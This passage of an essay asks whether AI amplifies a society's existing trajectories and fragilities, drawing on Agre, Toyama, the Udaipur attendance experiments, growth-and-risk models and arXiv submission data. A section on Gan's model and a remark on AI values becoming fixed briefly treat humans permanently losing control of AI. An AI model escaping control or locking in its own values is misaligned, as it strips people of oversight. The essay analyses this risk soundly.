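# Whether advanced AI amplifies the path a society is already on, and what makes a technology a fragility amplifier

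## The claim that technology amplifies what a society already is

The amplification thesis is the claim that a technology mainly magnifies the intentions, capacities and trends already present where people use it. Applied to artificial intelligence (AI), it implies that a society with honest officials and working schools will benefit more from the same systems than a society without them, and that the state of a society's institutions matters more than the design of the systems. The claim is older than present-day AI. Philip Agre, an information scholar at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed it around 2000 to explain the internet's role in politics, and the computer scientist Kentaro Toyama applied it to development aid a decade later. It often appears with a newer idea, that some technologies make an already strained society easier to break. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder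 of the AI company DeepMind, calls these technologies fragility amplifiers.

### One monitoring scheme, two institutions

Two experiments in Udaipur, a poor rural district in Rajasthan, India, show the pattern the thesis describes. In both, the local charity Seva Mandir tied pay to tamper-proof time stamps to reduce staff absence.

The charity first tried the idea in its own one-teacher village schools, where teachers were absent 44 percent of the time. In September 2003, it gave cameras to the teachers in 57 randomly chosen schools (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, *Incentives Work*, 2011). A pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day, and the day counted only if the two time-stamped photos were at least five hours apart and each showed at least eight children. Teachers with cameras earned between 500 and 1,300 rupees a month, depending on how many days they had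 worked, while teachers in 56 comparison schools were paid a flat 1,000. Over the next 30 months, absence averaged 21 percent in the camera schools and 42 percent in the others. After a year, pupils in the camera schools scored a modest 0.17 standard deviations higher on tests.

Seva Mandir then took a similar scheme to the district government, whose nurses were absent from their village health posts more than half the time. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008) describes the scheme. Each monitored nurse had to use a locked machine to stamp a register on the wall three times a day. The charity passed the records to the health administration, which had announced that it would dock the pay of any nurse absent for more than half of the monitored days in a month, and suspend her if she did it again. From May to October 2006, nurses at monitored single-nurse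 posts were present on 59 percent of monitored days, against 30 percent at comparison posts. From November to the following June, the figure was 43 percent for both groups. Nurses could claim days as "exempt", for a meeting or a survey for instance, and only their superiors could check the claims. The superiors let the exempt days accumulate, which made the penalties ineffective.

The comparison is imperfect because nobody randomly assigned the scheme to a good institution and a bad one, and the pay rules differed. A teacher gained or lost money with almost every extra day, while a nurse risked nothing until she had missed half the month. J-PAL's *Encouraging Teacher Attendance through Monitoring with Cameras in Rural Udaipur, India* also points out that the charity, Seva Mandir, controlled its own schools and could experiment with them. The government lacked that freedom. Still, in the nurses'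 first six months, the clocks roughly doubled attendance in the weak institution too. That lasted only as long as somebody acted on the records, and the clocks could not keep the administration willing to do so.

### Agre's model and the view it opposed

Agre proposed amplification as an "antidote" to technological determinism. In *The Dynamics of Policy in a Networked World*, Agre (1999) splits determinism into two ideas. The first is that technology develops by its own logic, without influence from the rest of society. The second is that technology alone determines its effects on society, whatever the context.

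Agre rejected both ideas, but a person can hold one without the other. Someone might think that nothing could have stopped the internet and still expect it to have different effects in Norway and Belarus. The amplification thesis contradicts only the idea about effects, so a person who thinks advanced AI is inevitable can still accept the thesis. Agre also noticed that people seldom defend determinism outright. Instead, they assume it when they use phrases such as "the impact of the internet", as if there were only one impact to find. He pointed out, for example, that a decentralized computer network does not necessarily bring about a decentralized society.

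Agre's 1999 draft gives a reason to expect amplification: neither the design nor the use of computer systems leaves much room for novelty. Designers usually begin by mapping the flows of information that an organization already has, and they write those flows into the software. Users take up a tool only in ways that they can imagine and that fit their existing habits and relationships.

Agre (2002) gave a fuller version three years later in *Real-Time Politics*. He starts from institutions, which for him include banking, the family, contract law and political parties. An institution gives its members roles, goals and familiar strategies for reaching those goals. People use a new technology to pursue the goals they already have by the methods they already know. Agre calls the combined effect of these actions a "force", and a force grows when the new tool lets people do more of what produces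 it. For example, he writes that the heavy users of online political information in the 1990s were mostly people who already cared about politics. This disappointed those who had hoped the internet would draw in everyone else. On Agre's model it was the natural result, and more activity among the already active could matter in its own right.

Agre's theory allows for major change, because he thinks of an institution as a settlement among groups that pull in different directions, and a technology does not strengthen all of them equally. If some grow stronger and others stay as they were, the settlement may no longer hold. The institution may then collapse, break up and take a new shape, or lose its functions to a rival. In the 1999 draft, he says real novelty is likely to turn up "downstream", after selective amplification has upset the balance of forces that gave rise to the institution.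 A sceptic who examines only the early uses of a technology will therefore be able to say each time that there is nothing new in them. Agre added that little of this had happened yet.

One of Agre's examples of such a chain comes from American elections. Candidates try to assemble a coalition just large enough to win. Cheaper computing lets both sides study public opinion more closely and aim more precisely at that target, which strengthens an existing tendency toward close results. The 2000 presidential election was so close that the result fell within the error margins of old voting equipment, and a political crisis followed. But the same research techniques also help parties draw electoral districts in their own favour, which produces safe seats and very few real contests. Agre writes that in those districts, this larger effect swamps the tendency toward close results.

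This example also shows a weakness of the model. If amplification can make elections either closer or less close, the model cannot predict which will happen until someone has measured the forces involved, and Agre concedes that forces long in equilibrium may become visible only once the equilibrium starts to move. He considers it ill-posed to ask what effect the internet will have on politics, because nobody has the information to add up all the ways people use it. In 1999 he notes that organizations get real productivity gains from computers only if they reorganize thoroughly, and that amplifying their existing practices is not enough. This seems to be a counterexample, but Agre replies that the reorganization will presumably amplify "deeper and more structural forces". He may be right, but if the model can always appeal to a deeper force, no evidence could refute it. It is more useful as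 advice on what to investigate than as a forecast.

Agre distinguishes the amplification claim from what he calls the reinforcement model, which predicts that the powerful will always stay on top and no structural change will occur. He associates that model with a 1982 study of American local governments by James Danziger and colleagues, who found that local politics shaped the computers in ways that left the distribution of power unchanged. Agre's own model leaves open whether structural change will occur, so each case has to be investigated.

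### Toyama's theory

Toyama came to the idea through disappointment. He helped start Microsoft's research laboratory in India and, in more than five years there, oversaw or joined over fifty projects that applied digital technology to the problems of poor communities. In a profile by Hindi (2026), *Are we doomed by AI?*, he recalls that most of them succeeded as research but had no effect in the world. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy, in an interview about his book *Geek Heresy* (2015), that the few successes each depended on a competent and committed organization running the project, and that the quality of the technology made no difference when the organization was dysfunctional.

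Toyama sets out the theory in a 2011 conference paper, *Technology as Amplifier in International Development*, arguing that information technology multiplies human intent and capacity rather than adding to them. People supply the direction and the skill, and the tool multiplies what they can do in that direction.

He gives no formula, but invented numbers show why the word "multiplicative" matters. Suppose one clinic delivers 10 units of useful care a day and another delivers 2. If a computer adds 3 units to each, they rise to 13 and 5, and the weaker clinic gains far more in proportion. If the computer instead multiplies output by 1.5, they rise to 15 and 3, and the gap between them widens from 8 to 12. A clinic that delivers nothing still delivers nothing, and an office whose staff use their posts to extract bribes starts below zero and falls further. The hope that handing out equipment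 will help the worst-off most is therefore consistent with an additive effect but not with a multiplicative one.

If the multiplier were the same for both clinics, the ratio between them would stay at five to one. Toyama expects the multiplier to be larger for those who start with more, because of differences in access, capacity and motivation.

Access is the familiar "digital divide". Technology costs money to buy, run, repair and replace. Toyama adds that producers widen the divide by designing for customers who can pay, with hardware for air-conditioned offices with steady power and software in the languages of rich populations. Africa has perhaps two thousand languages, but when he wrote, almost all the software in use there was in European ones. People don't buy products that don't suit them, so companies keep designing for those who already buy.

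Toyama asks the reader to imagine an academic and a very poor farmer from a remote village, each given the same internet-connected computer and 24 hours to raise as much money as possible for charity. The academic would easily raise more, thanks to education, confidence and well-placed acquaintances. Since the computers are identical, the difference must come from the people. Toyama considers this difference in capacity perhaps the greatest obstacle to using technology to reduce inequality.

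Motivation is the most delicate of the three. Aid workers who brought computers to villages were often surprised to find that the main users were young men playing games and watching films, and that few people used the language lessons or accounting tutorials. Toyama does not blame them. He argues that well-paid office workers don't spend their evenings on career advice either, and that someone who has done fourteen hours of menial labour has more reason not to. He also thinks that past experience shapes motivation, so a farmer whose harvest has always depended more on pests and weather than on effort has sensibly learned not to expect much from working harder.

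All three differences show up in his main case, the telecentre, a room with internet-connected computers that a government, company or charity opens in a poor village to speed its development. Enthusiasts in India called for one in each of the country's 640,000 villages. Most telecentres could not cover their running costs, which came to more than 100 dollars a month in a typical rural area, and many closed within months or a few years. In villages divided by caste, sponsors tended to put the centre in the busy upper-caste quarter, where lower-caste villagers would not go. The customers were largely educated young men, who came mostly for entertainment. The few centres that did well nearly always had a devoted charity or a gifted entrepreneur behind them, and Toyama calls having such a backer the single best predictor of success. That finding deserves some caution, because he describes the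 telecentre research as limited in rigour and scale, and because researchers who look for a devoted local backer after a centre has succeeded will usually find one.

Toyama draws three consequences for development projects. Technology cannot substitute for missing institutional capacity or human intent. It tends to increase existing inequalities. And projects do best when they add technology to an effort that already works, instead of using it to repair or replace a broken one. He particularly attacks the "myth of scale". Buying 100,000 computers is much easier than giving 100,000 children a real education, so planners are tempted to spread what spreads easily and count that as progress. He acknowledges that his argument leads to a circle, because technology projects need the competent, well-meaning people whom development is supposed to produce. Where such people are plentiful, they tend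 to find the technology for themselves.

### From theory to "law", and on to AI

By the time of *Geek Heresy*, Toyama was calling his principle the Law of Amplification and stating it more loosely. In the Chronicle of Philanthropy interview, the law is that technology amplifies underlying human forces, good or bad. He also extended it beyond technology. People who heard his talks told him that small loans to the poor work the same way, because a good entrepreneur builds a business with the credit while the poorest borrowers often end up with only debt. He came to apply the law to other packaged solutions, including charter schools and elections.

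He has since applied the law to AI in an essay published in September 2023 in the collection *AI in Arts and Entertainment*, by Abramovitch, Hervey and colleagues. He qualifies the law with "for the most part" and says AI is no exception to it. In his examples, ChatGPT helps honest writers brainstorm and bad students cheat, while face recognition helps careful police departments catch suspects and leads sloppy ones to arrest innocent people.

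The essay then uses the law to make predictions, which Agre was reluctant to do. Toyama identifies the relevant human forces from recent history and assumes that AI will strengthen them. Factory owners have replaced workers with machines whenever they could, so he expects employers to use AI to replace illustrators, programmers and writers. He rejects the reply that AI will only assist such people, because if one person with AI can do the work of ten, the company no longer needs the other nine. Since he thinks the trouble lies in the underlying forces, he argues that people should look for solutions in law, culture and social norms, not in better technology. He commends the Hollywood writers then on strike for seeking an agreement about who may replace whom. Earlier that year, in *AI and the future of work*, by Parker and four other researchers, he had predicted that the owners of creative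 technology would become the new mega-rich. The only benefit he could see was that mass hardship might produce the political will to contain inequality.

Toyama does not resolve a tension between his earlier and later claims. In 2011 his central point was that technology cannot substitute for human capacity where it is missing. In 2023 he expects AI to do increasingly everything that a person can, and he calls it an entity that can rival human intellect. If he is right about AI, it can supply at least some kinds of capacity, and it may help even a village school without a good teacher, where the 2011 theory would predict almost no benefit. Separating capacity from intent saves part of the theory. An employer who replaces ten illustrators with AI is using it in place of their skill, but the wish to cut costs is still the employer's, and AI magnifies what the employer can do about it. The nurses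 of Udaipur also fit this reading, since their administration lacked will, not technique. This version of the thesis holds for intent but is doubtful for capacity, which makes it significantly weaker than the 2011 theory.

Even the part of the law about intent assumes that the machine has no aims of its own. In Hindi's March 2026 profile, Toyama sets aside "rogue AI-type scenarios" and says he worries most that people will let AI do things for them that they would be better off doing themselves. He thinks whether AI improves or worsens human life depends on the moral choices that people make alongside it. That position is reasonable for a tool, but if a system pursued goals nobody had given it, there would be no human intent for it to amplify.

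### Two questions

Testing these ideas requires a few terms with fixed meanings. A trajectory is the direction and rate at which a specific feature of a society is changing before the technology arrives. The feature must be something like the share of days on which village health posts are open, rather than "the state of society". Fragility is the tendency of a system to suffer harm that grows faster than the shock that causes it. A hospital with a few spare beds may cope with twenty extra patients but be overwhelmed by forty, so doubling the shock far more than doubles the harm. Governance capacity is the ability of institutions to notice a problem, decide what to do and enforce the decision. Udaipur's health administration had the attendance records and had announced penalties, but it failed to enforce them.

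The debate about AI conflates two questions. One, about trajectories, is whether AI pushes a society further and faster in the direction it was already going, such as toward more inequality or better education. The other, about fragility, is whether AI makes societies easier to break. Answering yes to one does not settle the other. AI could amplify the strengths of a well-run health service and make it less fragile in an epidemic. It could also leave every visible trend unchanged while thousands of organizations came to rely on the same few systems, so that a single fault would stop them all at once. The two questions overlap in Agre's downstream effects, where strengthening an existing force brings down the institution.

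## Stating the claim so that evidence can decide it

Anyone who believes that AI amplifies society can explain almost any outcome that way, so the belief gives them no reason to expect one outcome over another. If unemployment rises after a country adopts AI, they can say that employers already wanted to cut costs and AI increased their ability to do so. If unemployment falls, they can say that AI magnified the enterprise of the country's people. Every society has both cost-cutters and entrepreneurs, so anyone who looks for the underlying force afterward will find one that fits.

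The claim becomes testable if its supporters specify the trajectory, measure, scale and time span before they see the results. For the trajectory, they have to state which earlier years they will measure it over. Otherwise they can later pick whichever period shows a trend that matches the result.

The same change can correctly be described as amplification or levelling, depending on the measure. The two clinics that illustrated Toyama's multiplicative claim deliver 10 and 2 units of care a day. Suppose computers raise these figures to 16 and 5. The gap between the clinics grows from 8 to 11, which looks like amplification, but the ratio falls from 5 to 3.2, which looks like levelling.

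Scale matters for a similar reason. If software helped the weakest workers in a firm most, but only the strongest firms bought it, it would narrow the gaps within those firms while widening the gaps between firms.

In the Udaipur experiments, the conclusion depends on the time span. In the first six months, the time clocks raised the nurses' attendance more than the cameras raised the teachers', so an observer who stopped there would have concluded that monitoring helped the weaker institution more. Over the next eight months the nurses' gain disappeared, which reverses that conclusion.

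A testable version of the thesis might include two predictions about school districts that adopt AI tutoring in 2027. By 2030, test scores will rise by the most points in the districts where they were rising fastest between 2020 and 2026, and the score gaps between these districts will widen more than the gaps between similar districts without the tutoring. If scores rise by the same amount everywhere, or most where they had been falling, the thesis is wrong about AI tutoring in those districts.

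### The interaction test

A regression with an interaction term puts this into a formula:

Y = a + bT + cS + d(T × S)

Y is the outcome. T is 1 for societies that have the technology and 0 for those that don't. S is the prior state, which researchers must measure before the technology arrives. The coefficient a is the outcome when T and S are both zero, and c is how much the outcome changes with each extra unit of S in societies without the technology. The technology's effect on a society is b + dS, so b is its effect where S is zero, and d is how much that effect changes with each extra unit of S.

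The value of b depends on where the zero of S lies, so it helps to choose a meaningful zero. Let S be a society's trend before the technology, in units per year, and Y its trend afterwards, so that zero means no change. If trends continue unchanged where the technology is absent, a is 0 and c is 1, and a society that gets the technology then has a trend of b + (1 + d)S.

| Pattern | Coefficients | What happens to trends |
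|---|---|---|
| Amplification | d above 0, b at or near 0 | Each keeps its direction and gets faster |
| Uniform effect | d = 0, b not 0 | All shift by the same amount |
| Levelling | d between −1 and 0 | Lower trends gain more, and the gap narrows |
| Redirection | b + (1 + d)S has the opposite sign to S | The trend reverses, because b outweighs (1 + d)S or because d is below −1 |

These patterns can overlap, since redirection concerns one society's direction and the others concern how societies compare.

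Suppose society A improves by 1 unit a year and society B worsens by 1. A technology that triples trends (b = 0, d = 2) gives +3 in A and −3 in B, so B declines three times as fast. A technology that adds 2 to every trend (b = 2, d = 0) gives +3 in A and +1 in B, so B starts to improve. Somebody who studied only A couldn't tell these technologies apart, because A's trend rises from 1 to 3 in both cases.

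Any b and d that sum to 2 will produce +3 in A. With b = 1 and d = 1, for instance, A goes to +3 while B stays at −1. A success story from one well-run country therefore cannot support the amplification thesis against the rival claim that the technology helps everyone. Adding B determines both coefficients but leaves no data to check them against. A third society would be most informative if it was standing still, because a technology that multiplies trends would leave it at zero and one that adds 2 would lift it to +2.

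The word "mainly" in the thesis also needs a definition. A reasonable one is that, for most of the societies in question, the part of the effect that depends on the prior state, dS, is larger than the common part, b. For A and B, this requires d to be positive and larger than the size of b. If any positive d were enough, a technology that rescued nearly every society would count as an amplifier as long as it helped strong societies slightly more than weak ones.

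Several things can make d misleading. Strong institutions may adopt a technology earlier and use more of it, so the comparison mixes the effect of the tool with how much it is used. This is one of Toyama's mechanisms, but a study should measure it separately from what happens when everyone has the same tool. A measure with a maximum produces levelling by itself, because a clinic that is already open on 95 percent of days cannot gain another 20 points. Luck also produces levelling, because some of the societies with the worst figures in a given year were just unfortunate and would have recovered anyway. To account for this, the test should include societies without the technology.

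Even a well-measured positive d doesn't establish its cause. Districts with honest officials often also have steadier electricity, and the electricity may make the computers useful. The thesis is about institutions and intent, so a supporter has to rule out other factors that vary with S, ideally by finding places where the institutions changed but the electricity supply didn't.

Testing for an interaction also takes a lot of data. Suppose half the societies in a study are strong and half weak, and half of each group gets the technology. The standard error of the difference between the two groups' effects is then twice the standard error of the average effect, so detecting a difference as large as the average effect takes four times as many societies. Samples that large are feasible for pupils, clinics or firms. But there are only about two hundred countries, and almost all of them are getting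 AI at about the same time, so a clean test of the thesis for whole nations is probably not feasible.

### Whether a faster path is the same path

Suppose the test supports amplification and a technology triples every trend. Each society might then reach the same destination it was already heading for, but sooner. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord offers a way to work out when getting there sooner is good.

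Ord draws humanity's future as a curve. Its height, v(t), is how good things are at time t, in units of value per year, and the curve stops at an end time τ. The total value of the future is the area under the curve from now until τ. This works only for theories of value in which the values of different moments can be added up, and Ord gives later years the same weight as earlier ones. He considers four simple ways of changing the curve. An advancement shifts it to the left, so that everything happens earlier by the same amount. A speed-up compresses it horizontally, so that later events are brought forward by more. A gain raises it by a fixed amount, and an enhancement multiplies its height.

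The formulas use only the value today (v₀), the value at the end (v_τ), the average value (v̄) and the length of the future. The formulas for advancements and speed-ups are approximations that hold for small changes. The examples in the table assume a future of 100 years in which value rises steadily from 1 to 5 units a year, for a total of 300.

| Change | Added value if the end date is fixed | Added value if the end comes sooner too | Example |
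|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement by δt years | (v_τ − v₀) δt | −v₀ δt | One year: +4 or −1 |
| Speed-up by a factor γ | (v_τ − v̄)(1 − 1/γ) τ | −v̄ (1 − 1/γ) τ | 1 percent: about +2 or −3 |
| Gain of δv | δv τ | Timing unchanged | 0.01 units a year: +1 |
| Enhancement by a factor γ | (γ − 1) v̄ τ | Timing unchanged | 1 percent: +3 |

An advancement that moves the curve one year to the left skips the coming year, which is worth 1. If humanity's end has a fixed date, the future gains an extra year at the far end, worth 5, and is better by 4. If the end also arrives a year earlier, nothing replaces the skipped year and the future is worse by 1.

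A technology that tripled all trends would be a very large speed-up in this scheme, and Ord's distinction matters more for it because a speed-up changes the length of the future by a proportion rather than a fixed number of years. But he doubts that many apparent speed-ups are real. If a breakthrough would have come later anyway, making it now only brings it forward, which counts as an advancement. He thinks this is probably true of agriculture, which arose independently in at least five parts of the world. If advanced AI is inevitable, as some people hold, whoever builds it first advances history by a few years at most.

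From a long-term perspective, advancements are also worth less than they seem, because their value does not grow with the length of the future. Ord compares them with reducing the risk of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent ruin. If humanity could last a million years and spend most of them at a high plateau, bringing all progress forward by a year would be worth about as much as raising the chance of surviving the near future by one part in a million. He thinks the improvement in survival is much easier to achieve.

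In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024), Ord argues that the value of advancing progress depends on whether doing so also brings humanity's end closer. Historical evidence can show that progress has made lives longer and richer, but not whether it has this other effect. If the Sun or an asteroid ends humanity, the date is fixed and advancing progress is good. If humanity ends because of a weapon it invents or because it exhausts its resources, advancing all progress brings the end forward. This lowers the total value of humanity's history, even though every year before the end is better than it would have been. Economic models tend to hide the problem by assuming an infinite future, in which there are always later gains to bring forward.

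Ord's argument counts against inferring "speeding up every trend is good" from "every trend is good", a step that is easy to miss in discussions of amplification. It is compatible with the view that progress is better than stagnation. Ord says he is not arguing that progress is bad, and he does not try to settle which kind of end is likelier. He adds that advancing some kinds of progress and not others could certainly help. But if advancing everything is harmful and advancing some parts is beneficial, then advancing the remaining parts is worse than advancing everything.

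### The case for hurrying

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) supports a more favourable view of speed. In the simplest version of its growth model, each level of technology has its own yearly risk of existential catastrophe, or hazard rate. For example, a world that knows how to build nuclear weapons has a different hazard rate from one that also knows how to deter their use. Humanity passes through these levels in order, and the total hazard it accumulates is the sum, over all levels, of the hazard rate multiplied by the time spent there. Moving faster reduces the time spent at each level, so the total falls.

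Suppose humanity has 50 years of dangerous technology ahead, at a hazard rate of 0.5 percent a year, and perfect safety after that. The accumulated hazard is 0.25, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.25), or 22 percent. If technology advances twice as fast and the annual hazard rate stays the same, the dangerous period lasts 25 years and the chance falls to 12 percent. If the dangerous period never ends, catastrophe is eventually certain at either speed. Halting progress doesn't help, because the world would then face its present hazard rate forever.

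To explain why later technology should be safer, Trammell and Aschenbrenner propose an "existential risk Kuznets curve", modeled on the idea that pollution rises and then falls as a country gets rich. A poor society adopts dangerous technology because it needs the goods. A richer one gets less from additional goods and has more to lose, so a sensible planner gives up more consumption for safety. In their model, long-term survival is possible only if the hazard falls fast enough, which requires the value of extra consumption to decline steeply enough as people get richer. They argue that the economic evidence supports such a decline.

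In their illustrative simulation, today's hazard is about 0.1 percent a year and the chance of long-term survival is about 65 percent. A sudden ten-year jump in technology raises that chance by roughly 0.7 percentage points. The 65 percent is not a forecast, since they chose some of the parameters to make the graph clear. The improvement is small because ten years at about 0.1 percent a year add up to a hazard of only about 1 percent, and skipping those years cannot remove more than that.

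Trammell and Aschenbrenner measure the probability that a catastrophe ever happens, while Ord measures the total value of the future, and one can change without the other. If some future invention is certain to kill everyone, faster progress leaves the probability at 100 percent, but humanity loses a year for every year of advancement. Ord accepts that an advancement could be good overall if it let humanity avoid the risk in the years it skipped. So they disagree mostly about whether danger comes from spending time with a technology or from inventing it.

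Trammell and Aschenbrenner call danger from the act of inventing "transition risk" and find that speed has an ambiguous effect on it. Suppose policy stays the same and the hazard rate is proportional to the speed of development raised to a power ζ. Doubling the speed halves the time and multiplies the hazard rate by 2^ζ, so the accumulated hazard changes by a factor of 2^(ζ − 1). With ζ = 0, speed doesn't affect the yearly risk, so the total halves. With ζ = 1, each discovery carries a fixed risk, so the total is the same at any speed. With ζ = 2, the total doubles, perhaps because laboratories that rush make more mistakes. Even at higher values of ζ, faster development can still reduce the total risk if policy improves, because people who expect a richer future have more reason to protect it.

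In a newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may easily be high. This is more cautious than claiming that faster is always safer, because it allows that growth above some rate adds risk. The conclusion also depends on somebody making the sacrifices for safety at the right time. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that a lack of coordination, or an AI whose values became fixed before anyone recognized the danger, could prevent this. A society that is bad at coordination may therefore reach the rising part of the Kuznets curve sooner but never reach the part where risk falls.

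### When only some processes speed up

Trammell and Aschenbrenner state plainly that the argument for hurrying depends on "a perfectly balanced acceleration", in which everything that affects the hazard advances together. Real technologies rarely produce that balance. AI may speed up invention a great deal while safety testing, professional training or lawmaking continues at close to its old pace.

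Suppose a dangerous technology is due in year 20 and the defence against it in year 15, so the society is on a safe path with five years to spare. Now suppose AI speeds up development, and each year with the danger but without the defence carries a 2 percent chance of disaster.

| What speeds up | Danger arrives | Defence arrives | Exposed years | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Year 20 | Year 15 | 0 | 0 |
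| Both, fivefold | Year 4 | Year 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Danger fivefold, defence twofold | Year 4 | Year 7.5 | 3.5 | 7 percent |
| Danger fivefold, defence not at all | Year 4 | Year 15 | 11 | 20 percent |

The last figure is 1 − 0.98¹¹. To prevent any exposed period, the defence has to arrive by year 4, which takes a speed-up of 3.75, less than the danger's 5. If the danger had been due in year 15 and the defence in year 20, a fivefold speed-up of both would have cut the exposed period from five years to one and the chance of disaster from about 10 percent to 2. This is a simplified version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case for speed.

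In the bottom row of the table, research on the danger and research on the defence both continued in their original directions. Somebody who checked the two trends separately would report that AI amplified one and left the other alone. Yet a society that was heading for safety now has a one-in-five chance of disaster. Speeding up one trend more than the other can therefore change where the society is heading. The speed of each trend doesn't reveal that change, so whoever applies the interaction test has to choose an outcome to measure, such as exposed years.

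Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a more extreme example. Suppose the hazard rate is A × x, where A is the level of technology and x stands for safety policies that improve on a fixed timetable, so that x = (1 + t)^(−2). If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the hazard accumulated over all time is 2, and humanity survives with a probability of e^(−2), or 14 percent. If technology grows as (1 + t)^1.5 and x is unchanged, the accumulated hazard is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. Acceleration is harmful here because x doesn't respond to A. When they let a sensible planner set x in light of A, the result reverses again. Whether faster technology is safer therefore depends on how quickly safety efforts react to it, and we can't get that speed from a model.

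The same gap limits what a slowdown can do. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger models and safety research. Each month a model is in use carries some danger, and so does each step to a stronger model. Slowing down spreads the same steps over more months, which leaves the danger of the steps unchanged and adds months of exposure to existing models. Delay therefore helps only if safety research reduces the danger during the extra time.

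Gan's scenario starts with an AI that can fully automate software engineering and ends with one that outperforms top human experts at virtually everything. At full speed this takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance that humans permanently lose control of AI, a figure based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the alternative, the company first spends a year using all its computing power for safety, then follows the original development schedule. Because its computing power doubles every six months, following the schedule a year later takes an eighth of that power instead of half, leaving more for safety research. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8 percent, and customers receive 13 percent less value over five years.

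That 8 percent assumes safety research is just productive enough for the plan to stay within its limits on risk and delay. Gan points out that nobody has measured that productivity. If it is lower, keeping the same limit on monthly risk could require years of delay. The scenario is much more useful for showing which quantity matters most than for estimating the danger.

### Ideas and checks in science

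Research is a good place to look for uneven acceleration because its fast and slow parts both leave records. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, September 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, the scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. But 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years.

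A backlog can grow even if AI speeds up every stage. If a laboratory produces 10 hypotheses a month and tests 8, its backlog grows by 2 a month. If AI raises those numbers to 15 and 10, the laboratory tests more than before, but its backlog grows by 5 a month.

Checking also uses up some of the time saved. Mihai Codreanu, one of the study's leaders, told the journalist Peter Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 89 percent of those who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of that time checking the output, and 46 percent spend more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours, a quarter is an hour and three-quarters, so the saving is still large. Checking differs greatly between fields. Researchers can check a mathematical proof with formal rules alone, but to check a predicted protein function they have to make the protein and test it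 in a living system. In an interview with Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Codreanu expected the need for clinical tests, replication and expert judgment to persist even as models become very good.

The survey recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted too many frequent users of AI. It relied on their own impressions of how their work had changed, and it had no comparison group of similar scientists without AI. It also did not measure the quality of the hypotheses in the backlog, so the growth may partly consist of ideas that a busier scientist would have rightly dropped. Untested hypotheses do no harm while they go unused. The danger in the example above came from using something before the defence was ready, and the scientific equivalent would be doctors or engineers relying on unchecked results. The survey gives decent evidence that the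 stages of research are moving at different speeds, but almost none that this has made science less reliable.

Data on actual use suggest the same. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. If scientists use an assistant mostly for reading and writing, it will help them produce more papers before it helps them run more experiments.

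The effect is visible at arXiv, the preprint server where researchers post papers before peer review and volunteer moderators screen submissions. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), an announcement published on 1 October 2026, reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators.

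These figures allow a rough comparison with the prior trajectory. Submissions doubled in the eight years to 2024, growing a little under 10 percent a year. At that rate there would have been about 24,700 in September 2026, so the actual number was some 15,600 higher. Boboris attributes part of the increase to AI tools. The trend continued in the same direction but much faster, which fits the amplification thesis. But nobody can estimate d from the total alone, because all of the world's researchers got the tools at about the same time, so there is no arXiv without AI to compare with, and because the total doesn't show whether prolific authors gained more than others.

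The server responded by limiting each submitter to two papers a month. According to Avasthi (2026), a critic of the policy, submitters may also have only three papers under consideration at once, and rejected papers count toward the limit. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap that gives the server time to improve its moderation tools. In terms of the danger and defence example, arXiv slowed the fast process to give itself time to speed up the slow one.

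The cap may not slow it much. The blogger telescoper (2026) noted that the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so large collaborations can take turns. Avasthi's more basic objection is that the number of volunteers now determines how much science enters the record each month, regardless of how much science people are doing. That is a fair description of the drawback. But without the cap, the volunteers would have the same hours for a growing number of papers, and would have to give each one less attention or let the queue lengthen.

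## Testing the claim on earlier technologies

Ocean-going ships, radio and mobile phones reached some places years before others, and those places had very different institutions. Researchers can therefore compare societies with and without each technology, which is hard to do for AI. Few set out to test the amplification thesis, but several estimated how a technology's effect varied with the society it reached, which the thesis depends on.

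### Atlantic trade and the power of kings

In the late fifteenth century, better rigging, hulls and navigation opened sea routes from western Europe to the Americas and around Africa to Asia. Britain, France, the Netherlands, Portugal and Spain did most of the trade, colonising and slaving that followed. In *The Rise of Europe*, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2005) asked why only some of these countries grew rich from it. They measured prosperity mainly by urbanisation, the share of people living in towns of at least 5,000, in 24 European countries from 1300 to 1850. They measured each country's prior state by scoring how tightly its institutions bound its ruler in 1400 and 1500, from 1 for a ruler with no regular limits to 7 for one who had to share power with bodies at least as strong.

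The interaction is large. By 1800, Atlantic trade had raised urbanisation by 15.7 percentage points more in a trading country that started with a score of 3, such as the Netherlands, than in one that started with a score of 1. In the same regression, the effect of trade is slightly below zero at a score of 1 and about 12 points at a score of 3. Without Atlantic trade, limits on the ruler made no detectable difference. Venice and Genoa had such limits but lacked easy access to the Atlantic, and their economies stopped developing. In the interaction test, with S set to zero at the lowest score, b is near zero and d is clearly positive, as the thesis predicts.

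Acemoglu and colleagues explain the difference by who collected the profits. In England, Parliament blocked many of the monopolies that the crown tried to create, so individuals and small partnerships carried on most overseas trade. In Portugal the Asian spice trade belonged to the crown, and in Spain a royal House of Trade in Seville ran commerce with the colonies, so trade enriched the monarchs and their allies. Profits from overseas trade were small beside a national economy but enormous for a private person. In early seventeenth-century England, £10,000 made someone very rich, and the Earl of Warwick earned at least £50,000 from privateering in a single year. He used his wealth against the king in the Civil War. In 1688 merchants gave William of Orange perhaps £800,000, enough to pay for a sizeable army.

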